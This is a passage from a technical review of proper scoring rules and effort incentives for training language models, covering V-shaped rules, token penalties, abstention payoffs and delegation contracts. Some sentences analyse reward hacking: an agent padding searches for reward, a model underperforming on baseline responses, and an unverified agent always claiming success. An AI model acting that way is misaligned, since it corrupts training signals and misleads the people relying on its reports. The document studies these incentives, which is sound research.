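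- The minimum takes the lowest confidence of any step. To reach 0.11, the model must give at least one step a confidence that low, which encourages it to single out the weakest one.

GPT-5 then judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME. The last column again gives the score of a constant report.

| Model | Steps correct | AUROC | Brier score | Constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.419 | 0.247 |
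| Qwen3-4B, product | 49.7% | 0.741 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-4B, minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

The minimum worked better for single steps, while the product was better calibrated for whole responses. Gemini's far lower Brier score comes from its accuracy, as Wu and colleagues also conclude. Yet none of the four scores better than reporting the same confidence every time, because miscalibration cancels out whatever information their confidence carries. The reward makes this likely. Under the minimum, raising the confidence of any step other than the lowest doesn't change the reward, so those confidences aren't trained. Under the product, ten steps at 0.8 get the same reward as nine at 1 and one at 0.11.

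Checking each sentence removes this ambiguity. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model scored each sentence, and the reward was the average log score over the response. On a fixed set of biographies, LoVeC's Brier score was 0.085, compared with 0.200 for LUQ, an earlier method that estimates confidence by comparing many sampled responses. The rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy was almost the same, at 0.65 for LoVeC and 0.64 for LUQ, so most of the improvement was in calibration. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster because it needs only one response.

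Averaging over sentences again favors safe, general statements. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informativeness and found that training preserved the length and factual accuracy of the responses. This is reassuring, but the responses could still have become vaguer, because a vague sentence can be as long as a precise one.

### Hedging words

People usually express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". Models use few of these words, according to research that *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes. In another experiment it cites, models asked to give their confidence as a number averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Words are also ambiguous about what is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh point out that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves open whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain.

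A model could still use hedging words consistently, even if people would read them differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by the share of the model's other sampled responses that did not contradict the sentence, then averaged this over all sentences with the same hedging phrase. The averages for different phrases were close together. When used to predict confidence in new sentences, they had an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

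The order of the phrases looked more stable across datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27, and it also fell for most other models. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore much more informative than which hedge it chooses.

A scoring rule is computed from a number, so training on hedging words requires converting the words to probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds such a conversion by collecting confidence scores for example sentences and fitting a probability distribution to each phrase. If a model's own use of a phrase shifts from one task to the next, a single conversion will misstate the model's confidence on some tasks. A model that states numbers doesn't need this step, and a program can turn the numbers into words afterwards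 for readers who prefer words.

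## Which rules make a forecaster work hardest

The earlier comparison of the Brier, log and spherical rules treats the forecaster's belief as fixed, but a forecaster can often improve it with effort before reporting it. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, give the example of a conference reviewer, who can judge a paper by its length and the grammatical errors in its introduction, or can read it carefully. A strictly proper rule gets an honest report in either case, but the organizer wants the reviewer to read carefully. Economists therefore ask which proper rule gives the strongest incentive to make the effort.

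### The effort gain

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, set up the problem as follows for a single yes-or-no event.

1. The designer and the forecaster both start from the same probability for the event, the prior μ.
2. The designer announces a proper rule whose scores all lie between 0 and 1.
3. The forecaster either reports at once or pays a cost to learn more. Learning replaces the prior with a new belief q, the posterior, which may be higher or lower than μ but equals μ on average.
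4. The forecaster reports, the outcome becomes known, and the rule determines the score.

Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster with belief q expects to score G(q), where G is the convex function behind the rule. A forecaster who skips the work expects G(μ). The difference is the effort gain:

effort gain = average of G(q) − G(μ).

The effort gain is never negative, because a convex curve's average height over several points is at least its height at their average. The forecaster does the work if the gain outweighs the effort required. A designer who doesn't know how much effort the work requires can still make it as likely as possible that the forecaster does it by maximizing the gain.

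Without limits on scores, the problem would have no solution, because doubling every score would double the gain from effort. The designer must also consider the difference between the expected scores with and without effort, because a rule that gave almost 1 for any report would give a hard-working forecaster a very high score but no reason to work.

### Why the best rule is V-shaped

Li and colleagues prove that the best rule for one event is V-shaped, with its kink at the prior. They do this by taking any permitted curve G and improving it.

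- Subtract the tangent to G at μ. This shifts all scores for "yes" by one constant and all scores for "no" by another, so the effort gain stays the same. The curve now touches zero at μ and is nowhere negative.
- Replace the curve with two straight lines, running from the point at μ to the curve's two ends. A convex curve never rises above such lines, so G(q) stays the same or rises for every q, while G(μ) remains zero. The effort gain therefore cannot fall.
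- The two lines are no steeper at the ends than the curve was, so the scores vary no more than before and the new rule is also permitted.

It remains to make the V as steep as the limits allow. If the slope jumps by D at the kink, switching the report from one side to the other changes the score by (1 − μ)D when the event occurs and by μD when it does not. Neither change may exceed 1, so the largest possible D is 1/max(μ, 1 − μ), and

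largest effort gain = average of max(q − μ, 0) / max(μ, 1 − μ).

*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) describes the V-shaped rule as a bet. The forecaster names an outcome, wins a prize if it happens and gets nothing otherwise. If the prior probability of "yes", μ, is at least one half, the prize is 1 for "no" and (1 − μ)/μ for "yes". Both bets then have the same expected value under the prior, so a forecaster who has learned nothing has no reason to prefer either. Any information about the outcome makes one bet better than the other.

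### Two worked cases

Suppose first that an event has a prior of 0.5, and research would move the belief to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.5 gives a score of 1 for a winning bet on either outcome. An uninformed forecaster wins half the time and an informed one wins 90% of the time, so the effort gain is 0.40. The Brier rule, scaled to fit between 0 and 1, gives a score of 1 − (1 − c)² if the event occurs and 1 − c² if it doesn't, where c is the reported probability. Research raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.91, a gain of 0.16. With this scaling, the effort gain always equals the variance of the posterior, here 0.4².

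Suppose an event has a prior of 0.8 and equally likely posteriors of 0.95 and 0.65. Under a V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.8, a correct bet on "yes" earns 0.25 and a correct bet on "no" earns 1, so either bet has an expected score of 0.20 at the prior. At 0.95 the forecaster bets on "yes" and expects 0.2375. At 0.65 the forecaster bets on "no" and expects 0.35, although the event is still more likely than not. The average is about 0.294, so the gain from effort is about 0.094. Under the Brier rule, the gain is the variance of the posterior, which is 0.15², or 0.0225. A V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.5 gives no gain, because the forecaster would bet on "yes" with or without the research.

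The table also includes the spherical rule, whose scores already run from 0 to 1, and a log rule restricted to reports between 1% and 99%, whose scores are rescaled to that range of 0 to 1.

| Rule | Prior 0.5, posterior 0.9 or 0.1 | Prior 0.8, posterior 0.95 or 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| V-shaped, kink at 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| V-shaped, kink at 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.094 |
| Brier | 0.16 | 0.0225 |
| Spherical | 0.20 | 0.020 |
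| Log, limited to 1–99% | 0.08 | 0.017 |

If a forecaster does the research only when it raises the expected score by more than 0.05, a forecaster with a prior of 0.8 will do it only under the rule with its kink at 0.8. That rule gives the weakest incentive of the five when the prior is 0.5.

The Brier rule falls further behind the best V-shaped rule as the research becomes less informative. If the belief moves up or down by d with equal probability, the Brier gain is d², while the best gain is proportional to d. Research that moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.51 or 0.49 has a gain of 0.01 under the best V-shaped rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule. This is because the Brier rule's smooth curve stays close to its tangent over such a short distance, while the V rises at full slope from its kink. Li and colleagues show that if the best possible gain is x, the Brier gain is at least x². The case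 with a prior of 0.5 meets this bound, since its Brier gain of 0.16 is the square of the best gain, 0.40.

Li and colleagues began with peer grading, in which students predict the marks that teaching staff will give to other students' homework. Homework has many parts, and the usual method of averaging a score for each part can leave little incentive to read carefully. Suppose there are ten parts, each equally likely to be right or wrong, and careful reading reveals whether each one is right with probability 0.1. Averaging ten V-shaped scores gives an effort gain of only 0.05. If the student may instead choose, after reading, which single part will count, reading helps whenever it reveals the answer for at least one part. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the gain is about 0.33. Li and colleagues prove that letting the forecaster choose in this way always achieves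 at least one eighth of the best possible gain.

### What the V-shaped rule gives up

The V-shaped rule maximizes effort by eliciting very little information. The designer learns only which side of the kink the forecaster's belief lies on, and the forecaster loses nothing by exaggerating within that side. The same is true of the abstention reward, which is also V-shaped.

Li and colleagues consider this a minor defect, because mixing in a small amount of any strictly proper rule makes the whole rule strictly proper. If the score is 90% V-shaped and 10% Brier, the effort gain falls from 0.40 to 0.376 in the case with a prior of 0.5, and from 0.094 to about 0.087 in the case with a prior of 0.8.

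However, the incentive to report exactly is then small too. A forecaster who believes 0.90 and reports 0.99 loses 0.0081 under the full Brier rule but only 0.00081 under the mixture. In theory, a perfectly rational forecaster would still report exactly, but someone who finds it slightly tiresome to work out an exact number may not bother. A designer who needs exact probabilities as well as effort has to give the strict rule more weight and accept a smaller gain in effort.

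### When the designer does not know what the forecaster can learn

The optimal V-shaped rule depends only on the prior. Chen and Yu show that it remains the best choice when the designer knows the prior but not how informative the research is, and wants to maximize the worst-case gain. An unknown prior makes the choice harder, because a V-shaped rule gives no gain from effort if the prior and every possible posterior lie on the same side of the kink.

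If the designer can list the possible situations, a linear program finds the best rule, which consists of straight pieces with several kinks. If the designer knows only that the situation is one of the two worked cases, the best rule has kinks at 0.5, where the slope rises by 0.14, and at 0.8, where it rises by 1.16. It guarantees a gain of 0.087 in either case, compared with 0.0225 for the Brier rule.

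An earlier version of the paper identifies two situations in which a familiar smooth rule is best. There, Chen and Yu limit the expected score of an honest forecaster to between 0 and 1, rather than every individual score. The log rule can then compete, although its penalties for single errors have no limit. Both results concern small amounts of learning and compare only smooth rules. For these, the effort gain is approximately

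½ · G″(μ) · variance of q,

so what matters is the curvature of G at the prior.

The Brier rule is optimal if the designer knows only a lower bound on the variance and that bound is close to zero. The prior could be anywhere, so the worst case is a prior at the point where the curve is flattest. The rescaled Brier curve, G(p) = (2p − 1)², has a curvature of 8 everywhere. No curve that stays between 0 and 1 can have a higher curvature at every point, because it would rise above 1 at one end.

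The log rule is optimal if the forecaster learns by repeated sampling, like someone who flips a biased coin to predict its next flip. A forecaster who starts with no idea of the bias and has seen n flips holds some belief μ that the next flip will be heads. One more flip changes this belief, and the variance of the change is

μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3)².

A forecaster therefore learns much less from the same flip when μ is near 0 or 1. At μ = 0.98, the variance and the Brier rule's effort gain are both about a thirteenth of their values at μ = 0.5. To reward another flip equally at every belief, a rule needs curvature proportional to 1/(μ(1 − μ)), which is the curvature of the log rule. With both rules scaled to the same range of expected scores, the Brier rule rewards another flip more when μ is between about 0.24 and 0.76, and the log rule rewards it more outside that range.

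These two results don't hold for larger amounts of learning, where Chen and Yu find that the Brier and log rules can both be far from optimal. They ran simulations with a signal that reveals the outcome with probability ρ and is otherwise an uninformative draw from the prior. The V-shaped rule did worst overall. When ρ was large, their computed rules with several kinks performed well and gave the most even incentives across priors. When ρ was small, the log rule did best. The approximation above explains the log rule's advantage, because the variance of q under such a signal is ρ²μ(1 − μ), which depends on μ in the same way as in coin flipping.

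Li and colleagues reach a milder conclusion about the Brier rule in their setting, where every score is bounded. They judge each rule by the smallest gain it guarantees across all situations with the same best possible gain. By that measure, no rule that ignores the prior can beat the Brier rule by more than a factor of 32. This factor is large, but it doesn't grow as the best possible gain shrinks.

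### When learning proceeds in steps

Research often takes time, and the forecaster can stop at any point. Li and Libgober study an analyst who looks for a red flag in a company's accounts before a takeover. In each period, searching takes effort and may turn up a flag. Finding nothing makes the analyst think a problem is less likely, because a search is more likely to turn up a flag if there is a problem. Nobody else can observe the search or its results. The designer of the scoring rule wants the analyst to keep searching for as long as possible.

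For a single step of the search, the best place for the kink in the scoring rule is the analyst's current belief, but that belief changes as the search continues. A kink fixed at the starting belief gives a weaker incentive late in the search, while with a kink placed where the belief will end up, the analyst may never start searching.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the company has a hidden problem. If it does, each week of searching has a 30% chance of finding proof. After three weeks without a finding, the chance of a problem falls to 44%. The table shows the highest weekly cost at which the analyst would start a search of up to four weeks, and the highest at which the analyst would search in the fourth week after finding nothing in the first three. The starting figure is the total effort gain divided by the expected weeks of work, which is just under three because a finding ends the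 search.

| Rule | Highest cost to start | Highest cost to continue in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| V-shaped, kink at 0.70 | 0.077 | 0.057 |
| V-shaped, kink at 0.65 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| V-shaped, kink at 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| Brier | 0.034 | 0.047 |

The analyst completes the plan only if the weekly cost is below both figures, so the best kink lies at about 0.65, between the starting belief and the later ones. In this example, a finding settles the question. Li and Libgober prove that in such cases a V-shaped rule applied to one final report is as good as any reward scheme, including those that change from week to week.

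They identify two other situations in which a single final report is enough. If finding nothing conveys no information, the forecaster's belief stays at the prior until a finding arrives, and the V-shaped rule with its kink at the prior is best throughout. If only one kind of finding is possible but it is not conclusive, some scoring rule is still optimal, although it may not be V-shaped. It may need a third option that gives some reward even if the forecaster is wrong. This option makes starting the search more attractive, because the forecaster may end it with a middling belief for which neither of the extreme options is good.

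Rewards that change over time can do better than a single final report when findings of both kinds are possible, none is conclusive, the belief drifts slowly and the search can last long enough. In a numerical example with ten periods, a single final report sustained the full search up to a cost of about 0.041 per period, while changing rewards sustained it up to 0.049. The rewards for stopping without a finding must fall over time, because if they rose, the analyst could stop working, wait and claim the higher reward later.

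### An index for repeated samples

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) also lets the forecaster decide when to stop, but measures success by the accuracy of the final forecast. The forecaster predicts the next flip of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and may first flip it any number of times at a fixed cost k per flip. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), compares this to modern weather forecasting, in which each additional run of a simulation takes computing time and the forecast chance of rain is roughly the share of runs with rain.

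If the true bias is x, the gain from one more flip after n flips is about G″(x)·x(1 − x)/(2n²). The forecaster stops when this falls to k, so the number of flips is proportional to 1/√k. The squared error of the resulting forecast is about x(1 − x)/n, which gives

expected squared error ≈ √(2k) · ∫ √(x(1 − x)/G″(x)) dx,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The integral is the rule's incentivization index for squared error, and a lower value means a more accurate forecast. Neyman and colleagues prove that the index ranks rules correctly once the cost per flip is small enough. The proof requires a curvature that stays above zero, which excludes the V-shaped rule. Away from its kink, that rule gives no reward for another flip that can't change the bet.

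For a fair comparison, each rule is scaled so that reporting 0.5 scores zero and a forecaster who knows the bias scores 1 on average. A rule that, before scaling, pays −√((1 − c)/c) when the event occurs and −√(c/(1 − c)) when it doesn't comes very close to minimizing expected squared error. It penalizes confident errors more severely than the log rule, but the differences in accuracy between the rules are modest. The formula gives an expected squared error about 1% higher under the log rule than under this one, and about 11% higher under the Brier rule.

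The ranking changes if large errors matter much more than small ones. According to Neyman, the log rule is close to optimal for the fourth power of the error, the Brier rule for the 16th, and the spherical rule for the 128th. Higher powers put more weight on the largest errors, which tend to occur when the bias is near one half. The milder rules have relatively more of their curvature there, so they encourage more flips in that range.

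## Whether the effort theory applies when effort is computation

A language model's effort consists mainly of reasoning tokens, the text it writes before giving an answer. The economic theory of effort applies only in part. It explains which rewards encourage a model to check its answers, but economists designed it for a client who must motivate a forecaster with limited payments. A model's developer sets both the reward and the penalty for effort.

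### Who pays for the tokens

In the theory, the forecaster's effort reduces its own payoff. With reasoning tokens, the developer or the user pays for the computing time, and an ordinary training reward does not subtract this cost. The model gains from any reasoning that raises its expected reward, however slightly, so a weak incentive favors as much reasoning as a strong one. The only remaining limit is the maximum response length, since a model that runs out of tokens may never reach an answer.

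A length penalty puts a price on tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes a penalty that depends on an effort level b, from 1 to 100, stated in the prompt. A response with ℓ reasoning tokens loses

min(C, k(b)·ℓ/L),

where L is a reference length, C is the largest possible deduction, and k(b) falls exponentially as b rises. Let p(ℓ) be the probability of solving the problem after ℓ tokens. Below the cap, the best length is the one at which another token adds exactly as much to this probability as it costs:

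p′(ℓ) = k(b)/L.

If the benefit of another token shrinks as a·e^(−ℓ/s), the best response length is ℓ = s·ln(aL/k(b)). Halving the per-token deduction k(b) lengthens the best response by about 0.69s tokens, and every one-point increase in b adds the same number of tokens. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation. It fails once the total deduction reaches C, because further tokens don't increase it.

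The same condition shows how a different reward would change the best length. If reasoning only makes the answer more likely to be right, another token is worth p′(ℓ) times the slope of E(p), the best expected reward. The slope is 1 for the correctness reward and 2p for correctness plus the Brier rule. With a fixed penalty per token, adding the Brier rule therefore makes further reasoning less rewarding when p is below one half and more rewarding when p is above it. At p = 0.1, a small increase in p earns a fifth as much as it would under the correctness reward alone.

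In theory, a uniform length penalty should suit easy and hard questions alike, because the model would use more tokens wherever the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. But *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that applying the same penalty to every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. This is probably because the chance of success on hard problems stays near zero until the reasoning is long, so training penalizes longer attempts well before any succeed. Some developers therefore vary the penalty by difficulty. The Adaptive Length Penalty, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, estimates difficulty from the share of correct responses and penalizes length less on harder questions.

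The theory also assumes that the client cannot observe effort, but a training program can count tokens and searches. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains an agent to search for information and rewards effort directly. Each tool call adds 0.5% to the reward for the answer, up to 15% for 30 calls. A wrong answer that earns no reward gets no bonus, so the agent gains nothing from searching alone. However, the program can't measure how much of the searching was useful, so the agent can still gain reward from unnecessary searches on a question it has already solved, although a separate penalty discourages repetition.

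### What the bound on scores stands for

The theory needs a limit on scores, usually a range from 0 to 1. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) explains that the upper limit caps what the client pays in any outcome, and the lower limit ensures that the forecaster never has to pay.

Training rewards are not money, so neither reason applies. A developer can multiply every reward by ten at no expense, and this has the same effect on the best length as dividing the penalty per token by ten. A developer who wants more reasoning can therefore lower the penalty, without looking for the rule that gets the most effort out of a fixed range of rewards.

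A limited range still helps keep training updates stable. A model might therefore learn more quickly or more reliably to put in effort under a rule with a large effort gain relative to its range, even if another rule with a smaller penalty per token has the same optimum. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

Group normalization removes the scale of the reward, so a given token penalty no longer has a fixed effect on training. Suppose half the responses in a group have 1,000 tokens and the other half 2,000, all are correct, and each token lowers the reward by 0.00001. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.98, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A penalty ten times as large would give the same advantages. But if half the responses of each length are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the difference of 1,000 tokens changes a response's advantage by 0.02 instead of 2. The same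 penalty thus has about 100 times as much influence on questions the model always gets right as on questions it gets right half the time. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does not divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the learning signal on the scale of the scoring rule.

Most of the theory also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. Liu and Saona give a counterexample in which an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a Brier rule scaled to pay up to 100, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, and an analyst who is cautious enough will prefer it. For such analysts, the best rule still has its kink at the prior, but the payments must also reflect their aversion to risk. Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize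 average reward, so the model may fit the standard assumption better than a person does. Group normalization breaks the assumption in the opposite direction from risk aversion, because it pushes reports toward certainty.

### A different prior for every question

The V-shaped rule gives the strongest incentive when its kink lies at the prior, so the client must know the prior. For a language model, the prior corresponds to the probability of success before further reasoning, which varies by question and changes as the model improves.

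A developer could estimate the prior for each question by sampling short responses and counting how many are correct. But if the model in training produces these responses, it can influence the estimate. For example, a reward for improvement over the short responses would encourage it to do badly on them. Estimates from a frozen copy of the model avoid this problem but become outdated as training continues.

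A developer who lacks an estimate for each question can spread the kink over many positions. Spreading it evenly for the abstention payoff gives correctness plus the Brier rule, whose incentive to check is weaker than that of a well-placed kink but never disappears. Varied questions are therefore a reason to use a smooth rule, even when effort is the main goal.

### Whether the model chooses its effort

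The forecaster in the theory knows the scoring rule, predicts the benefit of working and then decides whether to work. A model in training doesn't make that decision and can learn only from the amounts of reasoning it sometimes tries. The habits it forms persist after training, when it no longer receives rewards. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that the effort settings of recent models act more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that adapts to the task.

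Training can make effort depend on the prompt, but only if the reward does too. In *e1* (2025), models learned to follow an effort parameter when the reward depended on it. When they were trained with a small, fixed penalty on length instead, changing the parameter affected neither token count nor accuracy.

Some models weigh costs stated in the prompt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gave a model two options. It could answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or make a query, at a cost of k, to reveal a hidden danger to another agent. The query made the team succeed, and the model received a share α of the team's reward of 1. Querying therefore gave the model a higher net reward whenever α was above 0.35 + k.

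Across nine query costs, the share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to query in most cases differed from the predicted share by 0.013 on average. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average difference was 0.030. But Opus queried in 46.3% of the cases in which querying lowered its own reward, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9%. When asked, both models always correctly identified which option gave the higher reward. In their explanations, they sometimes prioritized protecting the other agent. A model can thus understand how a query cost affects its reward without acting on it. The experiment tested only the decision to query, so it doesn't show whether models would limit their own reasoning in response to a stated token price.

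### Solving and checking

In the theory, the forecaster can't influence the event being forecast, but a language model can use effort to change its answer. Solving makes the answer more likely to be correct, while checking shows whether it is likely to be correct without changing it. The comparison below is derived from the reward formulas and is not a published result.

Suppose a model starts with p = 0.5. Solving raises p to 0.7. Checking moves it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so the average remains 0.5. The highest and lowest possible values of each reward in the table differ by 1. The bet is the V-shaped rule with its kink at 0.5. The model bets on whether its answer is right and receives 1 if it wins. The last column shows solving on a hard question.

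| Reward | E(p), up to a constant | Solving: 0.5 to 0.7 | Checking: 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 | Solving: 0.1 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier only | −p(1 − p) | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| Bet | max(p, 1 − p) | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Correctness plus Brier | p²/2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Abstention, threshold 0.5 | max(0, p − 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The gain from solving depends on how steeply E(p) rises, and the gain from checking depends on how much it curves. Under the correctness reward, E(p) is a straight line, so the reward encourages only solving. The bet rewards checking the most, as the theory predicts, but it penalizes progress on hard questions. This is because a model that is almost certainly wrong can easily win by betting against itself, and solving part of the problem makes that bet less safe.

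A correctness reward can still encourage checks that lead to a new answer. If the model replaces its answer whenever p falls to 0.1, and the new answer again has p = 0.5, its overall probability of success rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so the check counts as part of solving. The correctness reward gives no incentive for a check that only lowers confidence, although that may be the result a user most needs.

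When each token carries a penalty, these differences determine whether solving and checking are worthwhile. Suppose each takes 1,000 tokens and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, so each reduces the reward by 0.10. With p = 0.5 at the start, solving is worthwhile under correctness only, correctness plus Brier, and the abstention rule. Of these three, only the abstention rule makes checking worthwhile. Checking adds just 0.08 under correctness plus Brier, so it would become worthwhile there if the penalty fell to 0.00007 per token.

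### The abstention payoff as a V-shaped rule

The abstention payoff combines the correctness reward with the bet on whether the answer is correct. At a threshold of 0.5 and on a range of 0 to 1, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. The payoffs are the same if the model must always answer and earns half a point for a correct answer and another half for winning the bet, because betting that its answer is wrong then earns 0.5 whether or not the answer is correct, just as abstaining does.

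- If it bets that the answer is right, it earns 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong.
- If it bets that the answer is wrong, it earns half a point either way, for the correct answer or for the winning bet.

Betting against the answer therefore earns the same reward as abstaining. At any other threshold t, the abstention payoff is also a weighted sum of a correctness reward and the V-shaped rule with its kink at t, plus a constant. The correctness reward takes up part of the range, so checking gains 0.20 here, compared with 0.40 under the bet alone. But it also prevents the model from raising its reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

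*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) describes the rule that maximizes effort as a threshold score with its kink at the prior. With an abstention payoff, the designer instead sets the kink according to how serious an error would be.

If a user knows how serious errors are, it is better to put the kink at the user's threshold. Suppose an answer has p = 0.8, and a check would move this to 0.95 or 0.65. A user with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the answer in either case, so the check is useless to them. The abstention payoff gives no reward for this check, while a V-shaped rule with its kink at the prior of 0.8 would give the largest possible reward. If the error penalty reflects the real harm and the token price reflects the real cost of computation, the model has the same incentive to check as the user.

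This argument assumes a single threshold. When users have different thresholds, a check that doesn't affect one user's decision may change another's, so a smoother rule is more suitable. The abstention payoff also works poorly as a training reward on hard problems, because raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't increase the payoff. Training that starts with such problems needs some reward for correctness alone.

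### When the agent buys its own computation

The theory's conflict of interest returns when one company delegates a task to another company's AI agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) gives the closest published model of this situation. A client receives the finished work but can't see which language model the agent used or how many tokens it spent. The client pays the agent a share α of the output's value, and the agent pays for the tokens.

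Accuracy after x tokens follows a curve with diminishing returns,

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−k(x − b))),

where M is the highest accuracy that the model can reach, k is the speed of improvement, and b is a number of burn-in tokens before any answer is correct. The agent maximizes αq(x) minus the token cost c·x. If it uses the model at all, its best budget is

x = b + (1/k)·ln(αMk/c).

If only one model is available and the agent is willing to take part, the client does best by giving the agent a share √(c/(Mk)) of the value. A larger share makes the agent reason more but leaves the client with less of the value. If the agent can also choose the model, it may switch to a better, more expensive one when its share is above some threshold. The client must then decide whether the switch is worth paying for.

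Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to several small models. In one pairing on mathematics problems, the accuracy ceiling was 50% for Llama 3.2 1B and 82% for Llama 3.2 3B, and each token of the larger model cost four times as much. The table applies their formulas to the fitted values. The client's value is the share of accuracy it keeps.

| Agent's share α | Model the agent uses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Client's value |
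|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14, best share for the 1B model | 1B | 509 | 43% | 37 |
| 0.37, where the agent switches | 3B | 592 | 70% | 45 |
| 1, agent keeps everything | 3B | 804 | 78% | 0 |

The client does best by paying just enough to make the agent switch. The agent then stops about 200 tokens earlier than it would if it received the full value of its work. Sreenivas and Larson use α = 1 as the benchmark in which the client and agent have no conflict of interest. A developer who trains a model can create the same conditions by rewarding the model with the full value of a correct answer and subtracting the full price of the tokens it uses.

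Their experiments used a simple learning algorithm as the agent, which chose a model and a token budget for each share offered. In this pairing, it switched models at a share of 0.41, compared with the predicted 0.37. When a much stronger language model chose instead, its choice of model broadly agreed with the theory, but its choice of budget did not.

The fitted curves cannot capture cases in which longer reasoning would lead to a worse answer. Each model answered every question once, and Sreenivas and Larson counted how many correct answers had finished within each budget, so the count cannot fall as the budget grows. It measures only how many correct answers are lost when responses are cut short. Sun and colleagues observed that models at higher effort settings sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower ones, though part of this was chance.

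The contract also pays only for accuracy, so, like the correctness reward, it gives no incentive for a check that does not change the answer. Paying for the score from a proper rule instead would provide that incentive, as long as the client can verify the outcome. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models an agent that chooses a hidden effort level and then reports whether it succeeded. If nobody verifies the result and reported success earns any bonus, the agent does best by always claiming success. A training program can usually compare the answer with a known solution, but a client often can't.

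### The closest use in training

In published work, no one appears to have trained a language model with a scoring rule chosen to maximize effort. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) uses the optimization framework of Li and colleagues to find rules for scoring text, not to make a model reason more.

In a similar but older approach, *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) rewards a chain of reasoning for its usefulness minus a penalty proportional to its length. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains that usefulness here means the increase in the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which is the improvement in its log score. Reasoning that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.34, so with a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the net reward is positive up to about 3,400 tokens. Models trained this way wrote longer reasoning for harder problems.

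*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for models that choose from a fixed list of options. The model can't change which option is correct, so its position is much like that of the forecaster in the theory.

1. A frozen copy of the model gives a probability for each option before any reasoning. Training uses only questions on which the highest probability is below 0.9.
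2. The model in training writes its reasoning.
3. The frozen copy reads the reasoning and gives new probabilities.
4. The reward is the improvement in a proper score, minus 0.0001 for each token beyond a budget.

The score from before the reasoning has little effect on training, because it is the same for every response to a question and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group average. It matters only when a group includes a response of eight tokens or fewer, which receives a reward of zero. In such a group, reasoning that makes the probabilities worse receives a lower reward than not reasoning.

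The scoring rule is smooth and has the same shape for every question. It gives extra weight to errors at high confidence, where users are likely to set their thresholds. Its curvature, calculated from the published formula, is about 2.3 at a probability of 0.875 and 0.64 at 0.5. A rule designed to maximize effort would instead bend at the frozen copy's first estimate for each question.

In a comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model, the choice of scoring rule mattered much less than the token budget. Pair accuracy is the share of question pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly, where the two questions differ in one decisive detail. Zhuang and colleagues measured length and calibration error on a separate set of questions.

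| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average reasoning tokens | Calibration error | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 0.090 | 60.4% |
| Brier rule, budget of 512 | 504 | 0.070 | 53.8% |
| Weighted rule, budget of 512 | 511 | 0.063 | 52.9% |
| Weighted rule, budget of 3,072 | 722 | 0.081 | 59.9% |
| Weighted rule, no length penalty | 1,186 | 0.094 | 61.7% |

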